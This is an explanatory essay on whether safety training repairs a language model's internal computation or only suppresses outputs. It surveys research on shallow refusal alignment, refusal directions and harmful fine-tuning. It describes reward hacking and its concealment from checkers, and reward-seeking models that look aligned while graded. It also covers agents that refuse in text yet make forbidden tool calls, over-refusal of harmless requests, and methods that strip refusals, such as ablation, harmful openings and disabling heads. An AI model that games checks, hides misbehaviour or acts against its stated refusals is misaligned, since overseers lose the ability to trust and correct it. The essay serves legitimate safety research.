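# Do behavioural safety fixes repair a model's reasoning or only its answers?

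## What it would mean to repair the reasoning and not only the answer

A behavioural safety fix is any training or edit meant to stop an AI model from producing an unwanted output. Developers use such fixes to make language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, refuse harmful requests, stop cheating on tasks or withhold dangerous information. They judge a fix mostly by putting questions to the corrected model and checking its answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 conference participants discussed, defines alignment in its glossary as fitting AI to intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

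Two copies of a model could go through different fixes and then give the same correct answers to everything their developer asks, even though the process that produced the bad answers is gone from one copy and only suppressed in the other. "Process" here means the computation inside the model that causes its output, whether or not the model writes any of it down. The difference between the copies matters when conditions change, for instance when a user words a request in an unusual way or another company trains the model further.

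### What training grades

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of connected units whose connection strengths are called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The intermediate numbers in this computation, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

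Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training, outlined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, producing a base model that does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The output names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, gambling law and calendar trivia. A model that had also been through post-training answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

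Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a chosen set of good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to give each reply a single score.

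All of these methods grade text. A reward model scores the reply and a test runs the code, but neither has access to the activations behind them, so two computations that produce the same text get the same score. Training also changes the computation, since every update alters the weights, but many different changes raise the score equally, including ones the developer did not intend. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". Testing usually has the same limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specification, so they stop when the outputs look right.

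### Four outcomes of a fix

A fix that produces the right answers may have any of four effects. Replacement changes or removes the process that produced the bad output. Suppression leaves that process intact but blocks its output. Narrowing ends the old behaviour in some contexts but not in others. Concealment removes the signs of the old behaviour while the behaviour continues. These effects can overlap. For example, a block that works only in English is both suppression and narrowing.

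In an invented example, a company trains a coding model by rewarding it for passing unit tests, which are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. The model can read the tests, and instead of solving the task, it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. The company notices, builds a checker that flags such code, and trains the model further with a penalty for each flag. It then tries the model on 1,000 new tasks of the same kind, again with visible tests and the same checker. The model passes them all without a flag. Any of the following could be true of this model.

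| Outcome | How the model now handles a task | What would bring out the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | It works out a program from the description of the task. | Nothing: its programs also pass hidden tests with new inputs. |
| Suppression | It still arrives at the look-up answer, a learned block stops it from writing that answer, and it falls back on an ordinary solution. | A little further training on unrelated code weakens the block, and the look-up code returns. |
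| Narrowing | It solves short exercises honestly, because the penalties fell on short exercises, and cheats on long jobs in large codebases. | Tasks of another length or kind. |
| Concealment | It still cheats, in a form the checker does not recognise, such as a formula fitted to the test inputs. | Hidden tests with new inputs, or a programmer who reads the code. |

Ten thousand more tasks of the same sort would not help the company tell the four models apart, because they differ only on things the tasks hold fixed. Concealment is the easiest to catch, since the programs themselves are wrong and a better test of outputs would detect that. Suppression is harder to catch because the suppressed model writes honest programs, so no test of its outputs under normal conditions will reveal a problem. The company arguably has what it wanted as long as the block holds and it controls how people use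 the model. That argument is much weaker if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

The same cheat can also have different causes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may cheat from a fixed habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards. Other models form beliefs about what the grader will reward and act on them, which they call reward-seeking. A penalty might well break the habit. But they warn that training a reward-seeking model against misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what earns reward, not its preferences, because such a model and a well-meaning one can look identical while a grader is watching. They present this as a risk. Their experiments measure how far a model follows the grader by changing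 its beliefs about what is rewarded, and they used checkpoints that had had no safety training.

### Shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers studied this problem well before they were trying to correct chatbots. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position, and all three rules work on new pictures made in the same way. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training set can show which rule the network learned.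 When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skill, but its goal all along had been to move right.

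When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, far more agents went for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. These agents met the moved coins during their original training, so the result is about preventing a shortcut. It leaves open whether the same few levels would remove a shortcut an agent had already learned, which is the situation a developer faces with a safety fix.

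The shortcut was less visible in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the network ranks an image with pneumonia above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two institutions combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

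Part of the 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. Ranking the same pooled test images by institution alone scored 0.861, and a network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the institution was right more than 99.9% of the time. Within a single institution's images, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. But the researchers also built training sets that differed only in how common the disease was at each hospital. With equal rates, the network did as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. With very unequal rates, its score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

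### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in February 2026 by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, draws a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service, explains the terms with the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

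The definition suggests a test that does not require examining the network's internals. A tester can vary details of a case that should matter and details that should not, and see which ones change the answer. For example, deceiving a spouse is more acceptable if the reason is a surprise party, but the day of the week should make no difference. A model whose answer changes with the weekday, or when a multiple-choice question becomes an open one, is responding to the wrong things, even if it answers the standard cases well. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might.

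*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one graded the models' verdicts. About half also asked for justifications, and 27 rated the quality of the reasoning, but none checked whether the justifications were related to how the model reached its verdict.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, suggests that the choice of cases can hide a lot about how a model reasons. Members of the public compared answers from six models with answers from lay people. On vignettes from the research literature, four of the six models were better than the lay people at picking out the morally relevant features. The researchers then wrote new cases, removing loaded words and leaving in irrelevant details. On these, no model was better than the lay people and three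 were worse, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been better on the first set. The models are old, and the researchers picked the best human answer for each case, so the results are little evidence of how today's systems compare with people. They are better evidence about the original vignettes, whose writers had already selected the relevant details.

### Restoring a process or replacing it

The word "repair" suggests that something worked before it broke, which is true in some cases. The hypothetical coding model may have written programs that worked out the answers until reinforcement learning taught it to look them up. The company could then try to restore the earlier process and compare the repaired model with a copy saved before the change. The CoinRun agent, however, never learned to seek the coin. It has no earlier working process to restore or compare against, so a fix would have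 to replace its only process with a new one.

Refusing harmful requests is closer to the second situation. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so there is no earlier, well-behaved assistant to go back to. Researchers disagree about how much post-training can build. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format and style to use. If so, a safety fix could do little more than select among processes the model already has.

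Lambert thinks that hypothesis is wrong. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to reason at length in writing and then score higher on many reasoning tests, so the training changes more than their style. But his evidence concerns ability and large amounts of training. For lighter post-training, he expects a milder version of the hypothesis to hold, in which training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. Many safety fixes are light in this sense. If Lambert is right, a small fix is probably less likely to replace a model's reasoning than to draw out what was already there, and a developer who claims to have replaced it should have evidence besides good answers.

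### Why the chain of thought is not the process

Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. The model produces this text token by token, just as it produces the answer. The text affects what follows, because each token becomes input for the next, and models solve harder problems when they can work in writing. But most of the computation behind each token never becomes text, so one can't simply read the model's process from its chain of thought.

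Written reasoning can still be very good evidence. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a tester asked a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. Without the reasoning, this would have looked like an arithmetic mistake. But the researchers consider written reasoning a poor tool for systematic measurement, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and what it does write often does not clearly match what it does. Researchers have to measure how closely a model's written reasoning corresponds to its behaviour, which they call faithfulness.

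A developer who penalises suspicious passages in the chain of thought is again grading text. The coding model might stop writing that it will look up the answers because it no longer looks them up, or it might keep looking them up without mentioning it.

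## Refusal training and the first words of a reply

Refusal training is a standard part of chat-model post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Researchers can partly measure its effect on the model's computation from outside, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model at each position in the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and found that safety training had mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. Their main models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which are small and now old.

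### Where the trained model differs from the base model

The researchers took 330 harmful instructions and had a compromised version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then ran every answer through a base model and its aligned counterpart, meaning the version with safety training, and compared the two models' predictions at each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let A(v) be the probability that the aligned model gives to token v as the next token, and B(v) the probability from the base model, both given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. The divergence at position k is

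D(k) = Σ A(v) · log [ A(v) / B(v) ]

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If there were only two possible tokens, and the aligned model gave them 90% and 10% while the base model gave them 10% and 90%, D(k) would be about 1.76.

On the harmful answers, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, which means the aligned model went on to predict each next token similarly to the base model. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens.

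In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues measured how much a changed opening can reduce harmful replies. They took the base models, which had had no safety training, started each reply with a stock refusal phrase and let the model continue. GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
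| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what was asked, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect on this test just by making such phrases likely. Among the aligned models, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

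The table shows that a changed opening would be enough, but not that the aligned models rely on one. To test that, the researchers examined replies that already contained the beginning of a harmful answer. With longer beginnings, the aligned models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half. The models could still produce the old continuation, so the refusal training had suppressed it.

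Experiments with further training gave more direct evidence. When Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama 2 on a small set of harmful examples, the share of its replies that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 88.9%, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. They repeated the training with a loss function that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, and the share rose to only 4.6%. The constraint also helped when they trained the model on a harmless task, writing database queries. The share of harmful replies rose to 15.4% without the constraint and 3.2% with it, and the model learned the task almost equally well either way.

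### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it, given that token. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the whole reply has zero probability even if the second is still 1. The usual training objective does not favour a model that has lowered both over one that has lowered only the first.

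The training data also doesn't teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what follows one.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe mathematically how strongly each token in a training example changes the model. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a model's tendency to continue text in the direction it has already taken. They assume that after some position in the reply, the base model gives each next token of the training example a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. If the model already predicts the rest of a refusal, training on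 those tokens changes it little.

The proof applies that idea to the network's last step, where the softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities. When one token has a probability above 1 − ε, the squared size of the softmax derivative is below 2ε, so a small change in the scores hardly moves the probabilities. Suppose also that the scores change at a rate of at most C as the weights change. Then the probabilities at late positions change at a rate below C√(2ε), and those positions contribute little to the first training update. That update barely changes the late predictions, so a slightly weaker version of the assumption holds for the next update, and the argument repeats for a fixed number of updates. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

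The assumption is much stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions that were each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They regard this as support for a "soft" version of the assumption rather than literal verification, because the same thing can be said in many ways.

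That is reasonable as an intuition, but it makes the bound uninformative. With ε at 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the limit is C, which would hold for any prediction. There is still a weaker effect, since a token that already has a probability of one half pushes on the scores roughly half as hard as a token that the model gave almost no chance. The theorem also requires the total change in the weights to stay small, so we can conclude little from it about long reinforcement-learning runs. It helps explain why the signal might favour the opening, but does not prove that it must.

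Bach and colleagues have a rival explanation, in which position itself matters. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive corrections from many terms of the loss, while the weights behind a late token receive them only from that token's own term. The two accounts differ on whether a model should learn readily from a surprising token late in a training reply, as Lyu and colleagues' account predicts.

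### Training on replies that begin badly

Qi and colleagues built examples of that kind. Each of their 256 safety examples had a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. Half the time they left out the harmful answer, and otherwise they cut it off at a random point between 1 and 100 tokens. The resulting text is incoherent, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce it. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary instructions, which they paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour.

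The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, and the model continued harmful openings much less often. Its rate of harmful completions fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after five-token openings and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40-token openings. General ability barely changed. A few hundred examples were enough to teach refusals that could start a hundred tokens into the reply, so a late position does not seem to prevent learning by itself. This favours the account based on predictability.

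The gains were smaller against a different kind of attack, in which a program searches for text to add to the request. Under this attack, the share of harmful replies to the 330 instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Deliberate further training on harmful data could still undo the fix.

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, then tested it on replies that began as refusals and turned harmful partway through. With 25 tokens of harmful text, the model completed the harmful answer in 3.8% of cases when that text came at the start and 18.4% when it came in the middle. For a second version, trained with harmful text at varying points, the figures were 6.5% at the start and 2.7% in the middle. The first version's recovery was therefore partly tied to the position of the harmful text in its training. In that respect the remedy for suppression produced some narrowing,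 and Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone is an incomplete goal.

### Putting a decision before the reply

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a short span at the start governs the rest of the reply and try to use it better. Their model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages. In one version of the training, the reward depends only on whether the final label matches the known nature of the conversation, so no judge has to read the reply.

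With that reward, the average share of safe replies on five test sets rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3. On the hardest set, which consists of attacks by human testers, Llama reached only 58.5%. Both models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a standard test for unwarranted refusals, the refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

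Experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest that such a model refuses because of the label rather than its assessment. When they trained a version of the Llama model without the assessment, it lost fairly little safety. A version with the assessment but no label lost the most safety of any variant, and it did worse against the human testers than the original model with no defence.

Overwriting the label with REFUSE made even the untrained models safe on every test conversation, provided they had instructions to use the format. This is the same as the refusal-phrase experiment, with a label in place of "I cannot". Overwriting the label with COMPLY made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer than them, so the training had changed how the models write replies as well as which label they choose.

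How far that change reached depended on the model. The researchers forced REFUSE, then added the beginning of a harmful answer. The trained Llama resisted short beginnings and weakened gradually as they got longer, whereas the trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than its untrained version. The method assumes that an attacker controls only the user's messages, and the protection may be enough in that case, but it still depends mostly on a few tokens. Other methods, which train models to reason at length about safety rules before they answer, need separate evidence.

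### What deeper divergence says about reasoning

Divergence at later tokens is too crude a measure to show that safety training has reached a model's reasoning. Qi and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't distinguish safer changes from more dangerous ones, so a model could move away from its base model and become more dangerous. They relied on their attack tests to show that their model had become safer.

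*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a signed measure. At each position in an unsafe reply, it subtracts the aligned model's log probability for the next token from the unaligned model's. A positive result means that safety training has made the unsafe token less likely. Ordinary training in this comparison averaged 3.3 over positions 20 to 100, and training in stages raised that to 9.0. Ordinary training therefore already had some effect well past the opening, so "shallow" is a matter of degree.

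Even suppression throughout a reply need not involve a new process in the model. Bach and colleagues produced it by filtering an aligned Llama model's output, without changing the weights. At each step, they compared the model's token scores with the base model's and lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more. The filter raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10 across the first 20 tokens, and cut harmful completions after a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%.

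Many of the tokens the base model favoured were line breaks, punctuation and the end-of-text marker, and few were explicitly harmful. Part of any divergence between a chat model and its base model is therefore stylistic.

A shallow effect in the reply also does not imply a shallow change in the network. "A few tokens deep" refers to positions in the text, but the network does a long computation before it produces the first token, and training may have altered all of it. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) compared activations for harmful requests alone, with the start of a refusal added, and with the start of a compliant answer added. In aligned models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal, whereas in models trained only to follow instructions they were closer to those for the compliant answer. This was true in every block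 of the network, including the earliest.

Li and Kim take this as a sign that safety training teaches a choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it, plus a few standard ways to refuse. They describe their evidence as necessary but not sufficient. A model could make that choice after working out what harm would follow, or because the request resembles others it learned to refuse, and the distances between activations would not show which. Work on the directions and circuits behind refusal comes closer to answering this.

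### Refusing in text and acting through tools

Tool use tests a model's decision to refuse in a setting where the first words of its reply matter less. Many models now work as agents, issuing structured commands called tool calls that make other software search a database, transfer money or change a file. A model that declines a request because of the harm it would do should also decline to make the call, but a model that has only learned which words to write after certain requests might still make it.

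In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in six fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. They collected 17,420 usable runs and counted how often a model refused the request in its final text but had made a forbidden tool call. With a system prompt that told the models to check authorisation first, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs with harmful requests. Among the runs that ended in a written refusal, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, the share was 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

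Some of these cases are less contradictory than they look. The calls come before the final text, so a model may have looked something up, seen that it was sensitive and declined to pass it on. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, and the tools had none of the access controls of a real system. Claude also did well in large part because it avoided tools. With a neutral prompt, it made no call in 74% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira found that in runs with at least one call, none of the six models stayed within the rules more than 24% of the time.

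Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, avoid the problem of order by giving a model matching requests in separate runs, one in plain chat and one with tools. Their benchmark has 2,304 prompts, and they tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools and an ordinary prompt, they made unsafe tool calls for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. The versions with tools were worded differently, asking for particular tools by name, which may account for part of the gap.

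Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept each request the same and changed the surrounding instructions step by step. Refusal rates in eight open models were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with an instruction to act than in plain chat. Much of the drop came as soon as tools were visible, even when the instructions still asked for an answer in prose. In both settings, the researchers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' activations, but with tools the models refused only when this internal signal of harm was considerably stronger than in plain chat.

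Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training, which mostly grades words, fully affects only the process that chooses words. Consistent with this, Rodríguez and colleagues found that partly different neurons carry the harm signal in chat and in tool use, but they could not determine which stage of training causes the difference. Gupta and colleagues restored a refusal-related signal to its level in chat, but this prevented only some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

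A model's written refusals and its actions are only partly separate. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied seven small open models that could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of their harmful tool calls. The researchers then trained models to refuse in plain text only, with no examples of tool use. Harmful calls became less frequent in the three combinations of model and training recipe that still used the tool normally for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run, and some harmful calls remained.

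## What refusal and preference training change inside the network

Experiments on a model's outputs can show that refusal training left the old answers available, but they reveal little about how the network comes to refuse. To study that, researchers examine activations, the values the network computes as it processes text. The models in these studies are transformers, the standard design for language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of several thousand neurons that processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

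### Reading activations and changing them

Mathematically, the list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a consistent difference between two kinds of input is a direction in that space. A linear probe looks for such a direction. To build one for toxicity, researchers collect activations from toxic and non-toxic comments and fit a vector w and a constant b so that

P(toxic) = σ(w · x + b)

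gives the right label as often as possible. Here x is the activation and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the probe also classifies new comments well, the activations contain information about toxicity.

The model may still not use the information a probe finds. A network computes many things that don't affect its next token, and a probe can also pick up a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest. For example, if all the harmful prompts in the probe's training data were short commands, it might detect short commands instead of harmfulness.

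In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation, run the rest of the computation and observe the output to test whether the network uses what they changed. They can add a direction to the activations (steering), remove a direction or a component (ablation), or copy in an activation from a run on a different input (activation patching). If the output changes, whatever they altered has an effect on it. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the altered part has no effect, because when researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate. Strong steering can also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

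### Toxic neurons that preference training left in place

An early study of this kind looked at offensive language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons in each. Every neuron i has an input vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly it responds, and an output vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion:

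MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

The researchers trained a toxicity probe that was right 94% of the time, then searched for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

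Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' weights hardly changed. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was above 0.99 between the old and new versions of every parameter. Small changes spread over the earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that the toxic neurons responded less. When the researchers multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458, so the training had suppressed the behaviour without removing the components that could produce it.

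In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found this explanation incomplete. In each original model, they changed only the toxic neurons, giving them the activations those neurons have after DPO. If DPO works mainly by quietening these neurons, this change should reproduce most of the drop in toxicity. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 23.9% of the drop in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

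The rest of the reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, a little over half of them contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues patched every neuron whose contribution had fallen, toxicity dropped further than it had under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two.

The reversal experiment therefore doesn't show that DPO worked through the seven toxic neurons, because amplifying them tenfold might make a model offensive whatever its training had changed. But the two studies agree on what matters for repair, since both found the neurons' output vectors almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "thinly masked". Both groups suspect that DPO's objective is partly responsible, because it discourages large departures from the original model and so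 favours many tiny adjustments over removing anything.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), studied how safety fine-tuning makes a model treat unsafe requests differently. They compared supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning on artificial data that combined a task, such as "design", with a safe object, such as a cycle, or an unsafe one, such as a bomb. All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that moved unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, the set of inputs they map to zero. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past safety training, produced activations closer to the safe cluster, and the model processed them as safe.

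In this account, safety training adds a sorting step and leaves most of the network unchanged. Safe behaviour then depends on how well the model sorts.

### The refusal direction

Refusal in chat models turned out to depend on a similarly simple signal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

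r = mean(x | harmful) − mean(x | harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the reply, then kept the candidate that worked best on a small validation set.

Removing the direction r from the activations at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing, and they produced unsafe answers to a separate set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Together, these results show that r affects refusal and is not just a correlate that a probe can detect. Removing r also showed that the models could still write the answers they had been refusing to give.

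It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect and acknowledge that it could instead represent "harm" or "danger". Their method can't easily separate these possibilities, because the two sets of instructions it compares differ in both harmfulness and whether the model refuses them. Later researchers have varied the comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, subtracts the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused, and checks by steering that the resulting direction controls refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

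There is also more than one such direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with those for safety refusals grouping together, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers explain this as a core that all the refusals share, plus features specific to each kind that shape its style. A single direction can therefore be used to control refusal, though it doesn't fully describe it.

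### Recognising harm and refusing it

To refuse a harmful request, a model must at least register that the request is harmful and turn that into a refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* summarises, found a separate direction for each step. They extracted the harmfulness direction at the instruction itself and the refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it, and intervening on the two had different effects. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the harmfulness signal remained, and the model complied with a request it had registered as harmful.

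Refusal can therefore fail at either step, recognising harm or acting on it. The network processed Jain and colleagues' jailbreaks as safe requests, so recognition failed. If a model detects harm but still complies, the second step has failed, and further training to recognise harmful requests would do little to help. The tool-using models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested fit this second pattern, because they detected harm but often failed to refuse.

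Finding a clear harm signal inside a corrected model shows that the model has information about harm, but not that it acts on that information, so the signal alone does not establish a repair. The signal may also predate the safety training, because the base model was trained on a great deal of text about what people consider harmful.

### Reasoning models whose refusal signal collapses

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where refusal fails in models that write a chain of thought. They trained a probe on 256 examples to predict from the last layer's activations whether a model would refuse, and it was more than 95% accurate on validation data. They then applied the probe to each token of the models' reasoning about harmful requests.

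In models with poor safety scores, such as the versions of Llama and Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the predicted chance of refusal rose and then levelled off at about the same value as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

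Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later abandons. But the probe may partly measure whether the topic is harmful, because its training examples of refusal came from a set of harmful requests and its examples of compliance came from ordinary conversations. In that case, the plateau would show that the model recognised the topic as harmful but did not intend to refuse until it reached the end of its reasoning.

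Yin and colleagues' interventions don't depend on that interpretation. They measured how much each attention head raised or lowered the refusal score where the score drops, and found a few heads that lowered it strongly. Switching off the 3% of heads with the strongest effect brought the share of harmful replies below 10%. Some heads were therefore helping to prevent refusals that the rest of the network could still produce. They don't recommend this as a fix, because the same heads may serve other purposes and other components can compensate for their loss.

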